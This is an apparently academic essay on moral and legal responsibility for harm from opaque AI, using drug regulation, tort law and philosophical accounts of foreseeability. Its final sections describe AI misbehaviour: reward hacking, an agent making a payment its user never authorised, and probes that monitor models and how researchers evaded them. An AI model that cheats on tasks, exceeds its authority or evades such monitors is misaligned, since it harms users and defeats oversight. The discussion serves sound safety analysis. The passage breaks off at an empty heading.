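Knowing the mechanism is still useful because it can replace some testing. Since 1997 the FDA has been able to accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence, and in February 2026 Prasad and Makary, then senior FDA officials, announced that this would become the default. Confirmatory evidence can include an account of how the drug works, while a drug with a "nebulous" mechanism may need further trials. In the same month, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) proposed a route to approval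 for treatments that only a few patients can ever try, such as gene editing for a very rare disease. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), the company would have to identify the biological cause of the disease and confirm that the treatment had reached its target, and would still have to show that patients improved.

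Interpretability could play a similar role for AI. It would be most useful for failures too rare or too dangerous for testers to observe, and least necessary for those they can count.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthetics since the 1840s, though researchers still disagree about how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Psychiatrists have used lithium to steady patients' moods since the middle of the twentieth century and still do not know exactly why it works.

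Responsibility does seem to require knowing a treatment's risks and how to monitor them, as with lithium. The dose that poisons a patient is not much higher than the dose that helps, so doctors regularly check the level in the blood. If a doctor never orders a blood test and the lithium poisons the patient, the doctor is to blame, even though nobody knows how lithium affects mood.

A smaller share of drugs remains unexplained than experts once thought. Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, started from an estimate that 7 per cent of approved drugs had no known primary target, the molecule in the body through which a drug produces its effect. They compared these drugs' chemical structures with those of substances with known targets, and searched the literature for confirmation. Only 13 FDA-approved drugs, about 1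 per cent of those they examined, still had no plausible target. In most cases, the compilers of the standard databases had missed a target that was already published.

However, the precedent depends mainly on what people knew when they began using a drug, and on that point it is stronger. According to Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues, at least half of all drugs date from a time when researchers tested substances on whole tissues and could only infer the targets. Lowe adds that metformin, a common diabetes drug, went through trials, approval and its whole patented life without a known mechanism. Accepted explanations can also be wrong. Pharmacologists believed that benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, acted on histamine and muscarinic receptors, but when Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues tested it, it had little effect on either.

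### London's argument from tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London applied this precedent to medical AI in 2019. He begins with an old ideal of expertise, in which experts can both produce a result and explain it. Structural engineers come close to this ideal because they understand the forces on a bridge well enough to calculate whether it will stand. London argues that medicine is different because its theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, so the findings of careful trials are frequently more reliable than the theories meant to explain them.

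Plausible explanations have even harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, believing this made the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that it did not. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol, which researchers hoped would protect them. The people who took the supplements developed more cancer than the control group, and more of them died.

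Doctors' reasoning is also partly opaque. When they adjust a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses, they often cannot say exactly what they based the judgement on. London infers that critics who insist on interpretable AI are asking for something medicine does not provide. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because its staff can follow the reasoning, it will miss illnesses that a better system would have found. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

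The conditions London sets for opaque systems are much like those for drugs. Regulators would limit each system to specific tasks on which it has been shown to be accurate. Developers would look for circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate, compare it with ordinary care in trials on new patients, and keep checking it once doctors were using it.

A well-known case suggests that this may not always be enough. A neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. London replies that the network was right about who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question.

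This defence of the network is fair, but somebody still has to notice that the questions differ. Checking the network against more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received the extra care. A trial on new patients might have exposed it, though perhaps only by harming some of them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

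Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply to London that a system's benefits depend on what doctors and patients do with its output. If doctors distrust or misread an opaque system, a less accurate but interpretable one may do more good. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes the related claim that even approximate explanations can improve the accuracy of doctors and AI working together. Trials can test such claims by comparing how patients fare when their doctors use each kind of system, so London could accept the claims that the evidence supports.

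### Mishra's standard of care without interpretability

London mainly asks whether doctors may use opaque systems. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, asks how anyone could judge a doctor who used one badly. Under the Bolam test in English law, a doctor is generally not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Expert witnesses usually apply the test by examining the doctor's reasoning. If the doctor diagnosed a stroke from a brain scan, the experts consider which features of the scan supported the diagnosis and what those features indicate about the brain. If a neural network supplied the diagnosis, the experts may have no such reasoning to examine.

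Mishra accepts that opacity can make the present standard unusable, but argues that the profession could adopt another one. Doctors could treat a model's output like the result of a laboratory test, and revise their opinion by an amount that depends on the model's record. Suppose that a doctor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a patient has had a stroke, and the model then reports one. In past cases, it has flagged 90 per cent of strokes and has wrongly flagged 5 per cent of patients without a stroke. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

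P(stroke | flag) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67

The doctor should now think a stroke likely, but there is still a one-in-three chance of a false alarm. Expert witnesses could fault a doctor who ignored the warning, or one who began a dangerous treatment without further checks, and they would not need to know how the model reads a scan. The calculation assumes that the doctor's first estimate came from other evidence. If it came from the same scan, a shadow may have led both the doctor and the model to the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a stroke.

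Mishra's proposal depends on patients doing at least as well under the new standard as under the old one, which only experiments can show. Mishra also concedes that the new standard might leave more cases where nobody is to blame, even if it reduced the total harm. Suppose a hospital's present method harms 100 patients a year, 80 of them through carelessness, and a new method would harm 50 despite everyone's best efforts. The harm would halve, but the number of patients with nobody to blame would rise from 20 to 50. Matthias would call these cases responsibility gaps. Mishra thinks it would be backwards to give up better treatment to avoid them, and suggests compensating patients without proof of fault, as New Zealand and Sweden do.

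In *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, Lang agrees that doctors may rely on accurate algorithms they do not understand, but worries about what happens after a mistake. Victims want to know that others will not be harmed in the same way, and hospitals normally provide that assurance by finding out what went wrong. If a system is right in 97 per cent of cases and nobody can examine its errors, the hospital may have to accept that it will keep failing patients in the other 3 per cent.

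### What the makers of thalidomide did wrong

Thalidomide is a useful test of these arguments because it caused harm by a mechanism that nobody understood for decades. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea or sleeplessness. Roughly 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, often with shortened or missing limbs, and many died in infancy. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961, after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to the malformations.

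In 2010, Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and colleagues in Japan found that thalidomide binds to cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. When the researchers gave zebrafish and chicks a form of cereblon that the drug could not bind, it largely protected them from the malformations.

The families obtained settlements before this discovery. In 1968 the British distributor, Distillers, settled with a first group for 40 per cent of what they would have received if they had won in court, on condition that they withdrew the accusation of negligence. In 1973 it agreed to a much larger settlement, worth about £20 million. In West Germany, a criminal trial of Grünenthal staff began in 1968. The company agreed in 1970 to pay 100 million marks for the children, and the court ended the trial later that year without a verdict.

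Settlements do not prove fault, but the accusations show what people blamed the companies for. Critics said the companies had advertised the drug as safe, even in pregnancy, without testing whether it was, and that Grünenthal had responded too slowly to reports of nerve damage in adults. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the drug because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. She did not know about cereblon or, at first, about the malformations.

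The companies did have a partial defence. Few firms then routinely tested drugs on pregnant animals, and rats and mice later proved largely resistant to thalidomide, so even a careful firm might have found nothing. Whether the makers should have foreseen malformations is therefore debatable, but their promise of safety in pregnancy without good evidence is much harder to excuse.

In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions of several company managers for harm whose mechanism was unknown. The company had kept selling a leather spray after customers reported breathing difficulties and fluid in their lungs, and chemists never established which ingredient was harmful. The court held it was enough that the trial court had ruled out other causes and found that the spray must have made the customers ill.

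Doctors also learned to prevent thalidomide from harming more children before anyone had found its target. When the FDA approved the drug in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, it required contraception and regular pregnancy tests. This partly answers Lang's objection, since people can prevent a harm from recurring if they know who is at risk, even if they do not know why. The objection still applies when nothing visible distinguishes the 3 per cent of patients whom a model fails. Interpretability might then help find what those patients have in common.

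### Unavoidably unsafe drugs

US law has a special rule for some medicines that remain dangerous however careful their makers are. Many state courts follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs. Section 402A, published in 1965, makes sellers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, so they must pay even if they took all possible care. Comment k to that section exempts "unavoidably unsafe products". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which often had serious side effects but protected people from a disease that almost always kills.

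To qualify, a maker must have prepared the product properly and given a proper warning, and the benefits must justify the risk. The exemption can also cover a new drug whose safety nobody can yet guarantee, if experience so far justifies selling it. California's Supreme Court extended the exemption to all prescription drugs in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), while courts in some other states decide drug by drug. European law has a related defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

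Comment k's protection does not depend on whether the maker can explain how the drug works. A company that understood its vaccine perfectly but could not make it safer would get the same protection as one that did not understand it at all. If courts extended the rule to AI, a developer would have to show that nobody could make the system safe for its intended use, that its benefits justified the danger, and that users had received a proper warning. The developer could not establish any of these by showing that its network was unreadable.

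The exemption can leave patients uncompensated, because those who suffer a side effect the maker properly warned about may have nobody to sue. Congress responded to this problem for childhood vaccines in 1986 by creating a fund that pays without proof of fault.

### How far a model resembles a drug

A drug is much easier to test than a general-purpose model. The company tests one molecule and then sells it at stated doses for stated illnesses. Human bodies are similar enough that researchers can learn a good deal about later patients from a few thousand volunteers. A doctor usually decides who takes the drug and can report side effects to the regulator. By contrast, the developer of a general-purpose model offers it to almost anyone, for tasks as different as drafting a will and managing a company's servers. Nobody has a complete list of these tasks, so testers can't draw a fair sample from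 it.

Developers also replace their models often, so a trial as long as a drug trial might end after the model was retired. Results for one version may not hold for the next, as UK AISI's tests of successive OpenAI models showed. Unlike a drug molecule, some models behave better when they detect signs of a test. Some users also work hard to make a model misbehave, whereas patients rarely look for ways to make a drug harm them.

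Harm from a model may also be harder to notice. Doctors linked thalidomide to malformations partly because missing limbs are rare. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway, and its maker withdrew it only in 2004, after selling it for five years. Bad advice from a chatbot is probably more like those heart attacks, because people already get plenty of bad advice elsewhere. A developer could add a lot more before anyone saw a pattern.

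In some respects, models are easier to investigate than drugs. A developer can run a model a million times at modest cost, return it to the moment before a mistake, and change a single detail to see what happens. No drug company can do this with a patient. Drug trials also miss a great deal. By the 3/n rule, a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases if a million people took the drug. Regulators therefore rely on reports from doctors and patients after a drug is approved.

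### Limiting uses or building institutions

Defenders of the drug precedent can reply that developers could make AI systems more like drugs. London's conditions would do this by restricting each system to the tasks it has been tested for. A program that looks for eye disease in photographs of diabetic patients' retinas has a stated purpose, a definite group of patients and a measurable error rate, so the comparison with drugs fits it well. A hospital could treat a general-purpose model similarly by using one fixed version for a task such as summarizing discharge letters and testing every update before adopting it. A doctor who used the model for something else would then have to justify that choice, much as doctors do when they prescribe a drug for an illness not on its label.

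Another possibility is to keep general-purpose models and build the institutions they lack. Medicine acquired many of its own only after disasters, and Congress began to require proof that drugs work the year after Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide. For AI, governments could take several steps that don't require anyone to understand a network's internal workings. They could require developers to record which version produced each harmful result and to report serious failures. They could also restrict dangerous uses to trained people and set up a fund for victims.

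Until such institutions exist, the precedent protects AI developers less than it protects drug companies. People can excuse a drug company for a side effect that nobody foresaw if it ran proper trials, kept to the approved uses and passed on warnings promptly. The position of a developer that tests a model on a few tasks and then advertises it as safe for every task is closer to that of Grünenthal, which promised that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy.

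## Whether removing opacity would close the gap

Suppose a developer meets the conditions London sets for opaque systems. It builds a model for the single task of deciding which patients in an emergency department need a doctor at once and which can wait. It tests the model in several hospitals and tells every buyer the result. Of every 10,000 emergencies, the model wrongly sends about 1 to the waiting room, while nurses working without it send 5. A group of hospitals that sees 20,000 emergencies a year buys it. One evening a woman comes in with chest pain from a tear in her aorta, the main artery from the heart. The model rates her as able to wait, the nurse follows the rating, and the woman dies.

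The developer and the hospital both expected about two misses a year, but neither could have known that this woman's case would be one of them. Whether better tools would make anyone responsible for her death depends on how specific knowledge must be for responsibility, and on whether ignorance was the only obstacle to it.

### How specific the foresight must be

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question with human examples. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) discuss the philosopher Manuel Vargas's example of Jeff, who decides at 15 to become a jerk because he thinks it will impress girls. Decades later, as a manager, he is rude to a group of employees while laying them off. In Vargas's telling, the rudeness is by then so ingrained that Jeff can't control it. Jeff seems to be to blame, although no teenager could have foreseen that scene. Fischer and Tognazzini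 reply that whether he could have foreseen the outcome depends on how one describes it. Jeff could not have foreseen that he would fire those people on that day in that manner, and he could not reasonably be expected to foresee that he would ever fire anyone. But he could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly, and they think he needs no more foresight than that to be responsible.

One can describe the woman's death at the same levels. The developer could not have foreseen that the model would fail her that evening. If its tests included patients with a torn aorta, it might have foreseen that the model would fail one of them. It certainly foresaw that the model would underrate some emergencies. If Fischer and Tognazzini are right, foreseeing that much is enough, and the developer did so without looking inside the network.

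Their view needs a limit, because every harm is foreseeable if it is described generally enough. A sensible limit is that the description must be specific enough to affect a decision. A hospital can do nothing if it knows only that a model might cause harm. If it learns that the model misses 1 emergency in 10,000, it can compare that rate with its nurses' rate. If it learns that most of the missed patients have torn aortas, it can scan more people with chest pain. Better tests and interpretability tools would give hospitals more knowledge of which kinds of patients a model misses.

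Such detail would also satisfy philosophers such as Vargas who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, require foresight of the exact kind of harm. An error rate alone might not meet this standard, but a test report that listed torn aortas among the failures would.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, states the knowledge condition in terms of probability. He has the decisions of AI systems in mind, but his definition fits a hospital equally well. Leaving out a refinement for ties, an agent who took action a meets the condition for outcome o if the agent believed that some available alternative a′ would have made o less likely:

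Pr(o | a) > Pr(o | a′)

If the hospital's only alternative was to rely on its nurses, the condition is not met, because the model lowered the chance of a miss from 5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The hospital would not be responsible, even though it knew the odds. If it could also have had a nurse re-examine everyone with chest pain, and expected this to halve the misses, the condition is met. Beckers leaves the cost of the alternative to a later judgement about blame, which he thinks requires more than responsibility.

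Knowing the odds can therefore count in a hospital's favour. A hospital that knew nothing about the model's errors might have an excuse for the death, while one that knew the model made fewer errors than its nurses has a justification. The family has nobody to blame in either case, so more knowledge may only change the reason. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, accept this result. They deny that responsibility gaps exist, and argue that some harms are blameless and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the others. They think the important question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

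Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) believe that gaps exist, but they describe a similar argument from manufacturing in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*. A customer may agree to accept batches of widgets in which up to 2.5 per cent are faulty. By this analogy, a cancer program that is right 97.5 per cent of the time would wrong nobody when it errs. One weakness of the analogy is that the customer agreed to the limit in advance, whereas the patient probably never heard of it.

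### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

The developer had no influence over the outcome when the model rated the woman, but it had influence earlier, when it decided to sell the model. Tracing means explaining blame for a later harm by an earlier choice, as in the typical case of the driver who had an epileptic seizure at the wheel. According to Fischer and Tognazzini, tracing requires control at the earlier time and foresight of the likely result.

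It can also explain why some ignorance is no excuse. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person without knowledge they later need. Miller's *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance* describes a Dr Adams who gives a patient a medicine to which the patient is fatally allergic. Adams did not know about the allergy, but he had turned down his nurse's offer of the patient's records, knowing that records often mention allergies. A developer who leaves everyone over 80 out of its tests to save money is in much the same position if the model then fails a patient of 82.

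If developers choose opacity, as Abungu holds, then choosing an unreadable network may also be a benighting act, one that causes their later ignorance. Blame can be traced back to that choice only if the choice was wrong. If the unreadable model misses 1 emergency in 10,000 and the best readable model misses 3 in 10,000, the developer had a good reason to choose the unreadable one.

Neglecting a duty is not enough for tracing either. In an example Miller takes from Smith, a secretary is told to survey her colleagues' blood types for a school project by her boss's daughter, but she reads a spy novel instead. A colleague then has an accident and bleeds to death because nobody knows his blood type. The secretary is to blame for ignoring her instructions but not for the death, because nobody could have expected it to result. Similarly, suppose that a developer skips a spell check of the model's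 messages that it had promised to do, and that the check would by chance have exposed the fault that killed the woman. The broken promise cannot be what makes the developer to blame for her death.

Some philosophers think tracing can justify blaming very few people. They hold that nobody is to blame for a benighting act unless they knew at the time that it was wrong. If the engineers left out older patients because the question never occurred to them, they are to blame only if this resulted from an earlier choice they knew was wrong. Often there is no such choice, so nobody is to blame. Critics object that people could then avoid blame by not thinking about whether their conduct is wrong. Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that those best able to foresee harmful behaviour currently have the least incentive to do so. If that is right, the objection is especially serious for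 AI.

Others doubt that tracing is needed. *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer 2016) reports Matt King's view that recklessness or negligence at the earlier time fully explains the blame. Andrew Khoury goes further, according to *More Trouble with Tracing* (Shabo 2014). He denies that people are to blame for the consequences of their actions, and treats consequences only as evidence of the attitude behind them. A developer who carelessly released the triage model would then be equally blameworthy in a year when nobody died. If Khoury is right, the developer is to blame only for running the risk, and type-level foresight is enough for that.

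### A developer who tests carefully and finds nothing

Suppose the developer had tested the model on 30,000 emergencies without a miss. By the 3/n rule, the developer still could not have ruled out a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, and would not have known which kinds of patient were in danger.

Miller's argument bears on this case. Tracing theorists disagree about whether blame for a harm requires that the person foresaw that kind of harm or only that they could reasonably have foreseen it. Fischer and Tognazzini think reasonable foreseeability is enough. Miller replies with the story of Jon, who throws his little brother's chocolate bar into a neighbour's yard, where a guard dog eats it and dies. Jon knew about the dog and knew that chocolate harms dogs, but did not put the two facts together. If this failure was blameless, Miller argues, then so was his ignorance of the danger, and most philosophers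 think blameless ignorance excuses. Jon would be to blame for taking the chocolate but not for the dog's death, although he could have foreseen it.

A company can fail in the same way. Suppose its engineers knew the model treats a fast pulse as an important warning sign, and its medical advisers knew beta blockers, a common heart medicine, slow the pulse. Anyone who combined these facts could have foreseen that the model would underrate some patients on beta blockers, including the woman with the torn aorta. Nobody did, though the company held every review a careful company would. On Miller's view, the company is not to blame for her death. A defender of Fischer and Tognazzini could still blame it, but would have to give up the principle that blameless ignorance is an excuse.

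Tracing therefore does not clearly cover a developer who has done everything it should. Better tools could make such cases rarer, because careful developers could be expected to notice more. If an interpretability tool had listed the signs the model relies on, with a fast pulse at the top, any doctor who read the list might have thought of beta blockers. But no developer can be certain of having found every kind of failure, so some would still do everything they should and miss one.

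Shabo suggests that a person might sometimes be to blame even if the blame can't be traced to any single moment. His example is someone whose character slowly deteriorates through many free choices, none of which made the result foreseeable. A developer might similarly reuse old data one year, drop a minor check the next and shorten its reviews the year after, until the model is unsafe. Shabo offers his suggestion as the outline of a compromise and says he does not know whether it will succeed.

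### Lior's argument and the division of fault

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, defends type-level foresight in law. She divides AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. The missed aorta is a malfunction, and Lior thinks the harm from malfunctions is usually foreseeable. Alignment failures are harder to foresee, because experts warn about them in general but can rarely say which one will occur. Lior argues that courts should judge foreseeability in general terms in such cases, because AI companies know about the alignment problem and sell their products anyway. If courts demanded more specific foresight, the companies could use the problem to escape liability altogether.

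US law leaves room for this approach. A jury may find a harm foreseeable if it came from a general type of risk that a reasonable person would have tried to reduce, even if nobody could have predicted how it would happen. But Lior also mentions the thought experiment of an AI that uses up the earth's resources making paperclips, and concludes that catastrophic risks from AI are foreseeable. If risks were described that generally, almost any harm from AI would be foreseeable. Foreseeability would then no longer help courts tell careful developers from careless ones, so courts would have to rely entirely on the precautions each developer had taken.

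Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, thinks Lior's argument solves only the easier half of the problem. General foreseeability can establish that somebody had a duty of care, but it does not settle how to divide the fault when several parties contributed to the harm. In the triage case, the developer, the hospital and the nurse all knew that the model misses 1 emergency in 10,000, so that knowledge does not determine each one's share of the fault.

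Yao wants courts to examine the log of what people asked a system to do and what it did. In one case, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. A log could show that he had authorised the search for access but not the payment. In the triage case, a log might show that the hospital had changed the model's settings, or that the nurse had closed a warning unread. Yao does not think interpretability is reliable enough to serve as evidence in court. A court might not need it for this purpose, since the court can compare instructions with actions without knowing what happened inside the network.

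Lior has a partial answer to Yao. She would treat whoever can best influence an AI system as its principal, like an employer, and would hold multiple principals jointly and severally liable. The woman's family could then collect the full compensation from either the developer or the hospital, but the two would still have to settle how much each should pay.

### Gaps that would remain in a transparent system

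Suppose interpretability succeeds completely, and engineers can show exactly why the model rated the woman as it did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and the explanation would help with some more than others. A culpability gap exists if nobody deserves blame for her death. A moral accountability gap exists if the nurse cannot explain to the family why she told the woman to wait. A public accountability gap exists if a public hospital cannot explain its decisions to citizens, for instance because a private contractor now makes the important choices. An active responsibility gap exists if the people who design, buy and use the model do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

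The engineers' explanation would help the nurse answer the family, but it would not oblige the contractor to publish anything or give a purchasing manager a reason to care about safety. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the hope that better technology alone will solve such problems.

A culpability gap can also arise because many people contribute to a result and each has too small a part in it to deserve the blame. Suppose that the hospital will buy the triage model only if it is accurate enough and the staff have enough training to use it. Three managers vote on each question separately:

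| Manager | Accurate enough? | Enough training? | Should the hospital buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | |

The hospital buys the model because each question got a majority, although two of the three managers thought it shouldn't buy it. If untrained staff misuse the model, B can say that he warned about training, C that she opposed the purchase, and A that he had only one vote of three. Nothing about the model or the vote is hidden. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a theorem by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about decisions of this type. According to the theorem, a procedure can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmentation only if one person dictates the result. Fragmentation roughly means that different members are responsible for different features of the outcome.

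Lack of control is another source of gaps. A nurse with 40 patients an hour may have a perfect explanation on her screen but no time to act on it. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) defines a control gap as a difference between the control an agent exercises and the control it morally ought to have. The nurse would have such a gap no matter how well anyone understood the model. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that human overseers without a meaningful choice felt less connected to the crash and less knowledgeable than those who had one. These reports of how people felt don't settle who was responsible, but they suggest that overseers given information but no real choice may not feel informed.

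Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the system, so an attribution graph that satisfied the engineers would probably mean nothing to the nurse. People cannot fill a responsibility gap by blaming the machine, either. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), AI systems cannot bear moral responsibility because they lack consciousness and any concept of punishment, and better engineering will not change this.

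### Whether the nurse needs the system's reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, think that one kind of explanation is essential. Their argument has three steps:

1. Developers may be unable to foresee a system's mistakes, and if only they were responsible, users would have little incentive to be careful. So important decisions often need a human in the loop, who receives the system's recommendation and is directly responsible for the decision.
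2. This person can be responsible only if they know enough about what they are deciding.
3. A bare recommendation does not tell them enough. They need an explanation, preferably one that gives the reasons for the recommendation.

Their main example is Herbert, a personnel manager whose company uses a program to rank job applicants. The program ranks April, a black woman, last, perhaps because of her race and sex. If Herbert sees only the ranking and rejects her, he may be responsible for rejecting her application but not for discriminating against her, since he did not know he was doing so.

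Reasons matter most when the person and the system disagree. Suppose the nurse thought the woman looked seriously ill. Without reasons, she could only compare track records, and since the model makes fewer mistakes than nurses, she would usually be right to defer to it. Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist in this position who suspects a tumour is malignant but defers to a more accurate program, and the patient dies. Now suppose the nurse could see the model's reasons, which were a normal pulse and no family history of heart disease. She might have known that the woman took beta blockers, or have just learned from the woman that her father had died of a torn aorta. She could then have seen that the model's reasons did not apply and called a doctor. Baum and colleagues observe that a person and a system may each have half of the relevant information, and that the person cannot combine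 the halves without knowing what the system relied on.

Their argument is persuasive for decisions that somebody has the time and authority to change. It also requires the explanations to be true. If the model gave a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its rating, the nurse would feel better informed than she was, and others might blame her for trusting it. Mechanistic interpretability could help by checking whether the stated reason influenced the rating. But a defender of type-level foresight can reply that the nurse does not need to know the model's reasons to be responsible for relying on it. If she knows when it tends to fail and still follows it in such a case, others can blame her for that choice.

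### An abundance of responsible people

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, holds that AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. He understands responsibility as answerability, the duty to account for one's conduct to those it affected. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault and did not foresee it. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology.

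By this standard, the developer's engineers and testers, the hospital and the nurse are probably all answerable for the woman's death, because each contributed to it and had a duty to guard against missed emergencies. Opacity does not excuse any of them. Kiener distinguishes answering from explaining in detail, and thinks a driver who did his best and failed through bad luck may need to say little more than that.

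Most philosophers do not recognise this form of responsibility. David Shoemaker holds that the lorry driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement. Kiener says that he has no conclusive argument, only the best explanation of what people owe one another after an accident. His thesis is also compatible with much of what Matthias wrote, because Matthias was concerned with blame. A family might hear from a dozen answerable people and still find nobody who deserved blame.

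Lang and colleagues accept that nobody may be to blame in such cases, and propose that doctors, hospitals, programmers and their companies each voluntarily take on part of the responsibility. They reject "buck-passing", in which one person, such as the nurse, ends up with all of it. Their proposal depends on people being willing to take responsibility when they could truthfully say they did nothing wrong. Better tools would give those people more to offer the family, since a developer that knows why the model failed can explain the fault and show that it is fixed.

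The table compares what further progress would change on each account of responsibility.

| Account of responsibility | Better interpretability | Better testing |
|---|---|---|
| Blame requires foresight of the particular harm (Matthias) | Helps only if someone can inspect the case before the harm occurs | Changes almost nothing, because an error rate does not identify the next victim |
| Blame requires foresight of the type of harm (Fischer and Tognazzini) | Can reveal types of failure that no tester thought of | Shows which types occur and how often |
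| Blame requires culpable ignorance or actual foresight (Miller) | Makes it harder to excuse a developer who never looked inside | Makes skipped tests harder to excuse, but strengthens the excuse of a careful developer |
| The person in the loop needs the system's reasons (Baum and colleagues) | Essential, if the explanations are true and the user can understand them | Shows when to trust the system, but not why it made a recommendation |
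| Responsibility requires adequate control (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks) | Helps only people who have the time and power to intervene | Shows where people need more control, but does not provide it |
| Everyone who caused the harm and had a duty to guard against it must answer for it (Kiener) | Improves the answers without changing who owes them | Helps people to show that they took care |

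## How far interpretability has got with frontier models

Nobody can yet explain exactly why frontier models, the most capable systems of their time, do everything they do. Existing tools may still reveal enough to weaken the opacity premise. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report drawing on 25 expert interviews, divides AI oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Interpretability could contribute to all three, but each bears differently on responsibility. Investigators who explain a harm help people to answer for it, and operators who detect one in progress may be able to stop it. But refuting the claim that makers cannot predict what their machines will do requires foreseeing failures before release.

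### Explaining a behaviour after it happened

Investigators have the easiest of these tasks because they know which behaviour to explain, can restart the model from just before it acted, and need evidence about only one occasion. Lindsey writes that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which circumstances drove its decision, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has recently put a lot of work into such investigations. Researchers can now sometimes find the cause of a particular answer inside a commercial model.

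Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts that researchers tried on a small model. Investigators also need access to the model, however good their tools are. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to Henry, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

An explanation found after a harm does not show that the developer could have foreseen that harm. The explanation matters more if the same kind of harm happens again. A developer that has learned why one model attacked a stranger's software project has much less excuse if its next model does so for the same reason.

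### Detecting misbehaviour as it happens

Operators can watch a model's internal activity with a probe, a small classifier trained on examples that researchers have labelled. In its simplest form, a probe takes a list of activations x and computes

p = σ(w·x + b)

where w and b are numbers set in training and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe raises an alarm if p exceeds a chosen threshold. This takes very little computing, because the model has already produced x in the course of its work.

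Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company found a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating and built probes that detect it in real time. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

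A probe can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose agents cheat in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and a probe catches 95 per cent of the cheating but also flags 1 per cent of honest runs. In 100,000 runs, it will catch 95 of the 100 cases of cheating and flag 999 honest runs, so only about 1 alarm in 12 is correct. An operator could still use the probe to choose which runs to examine more closely, but probably not to shut agents down automatically.

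Probes can also fail when a model or a person tries to evade them. Henry cites an experiment in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. A developer who trains a model to avoid setting off a probe might get the same result by accident.

A working monitor can supply case-level foresight, just as checking an answer before it takes effect does. But if the alarm sounds only a second before an agent's harmful command runs, an automatic system can still block the command, though a person usually can't react in time.

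### Foreseeing misbehaviour before release

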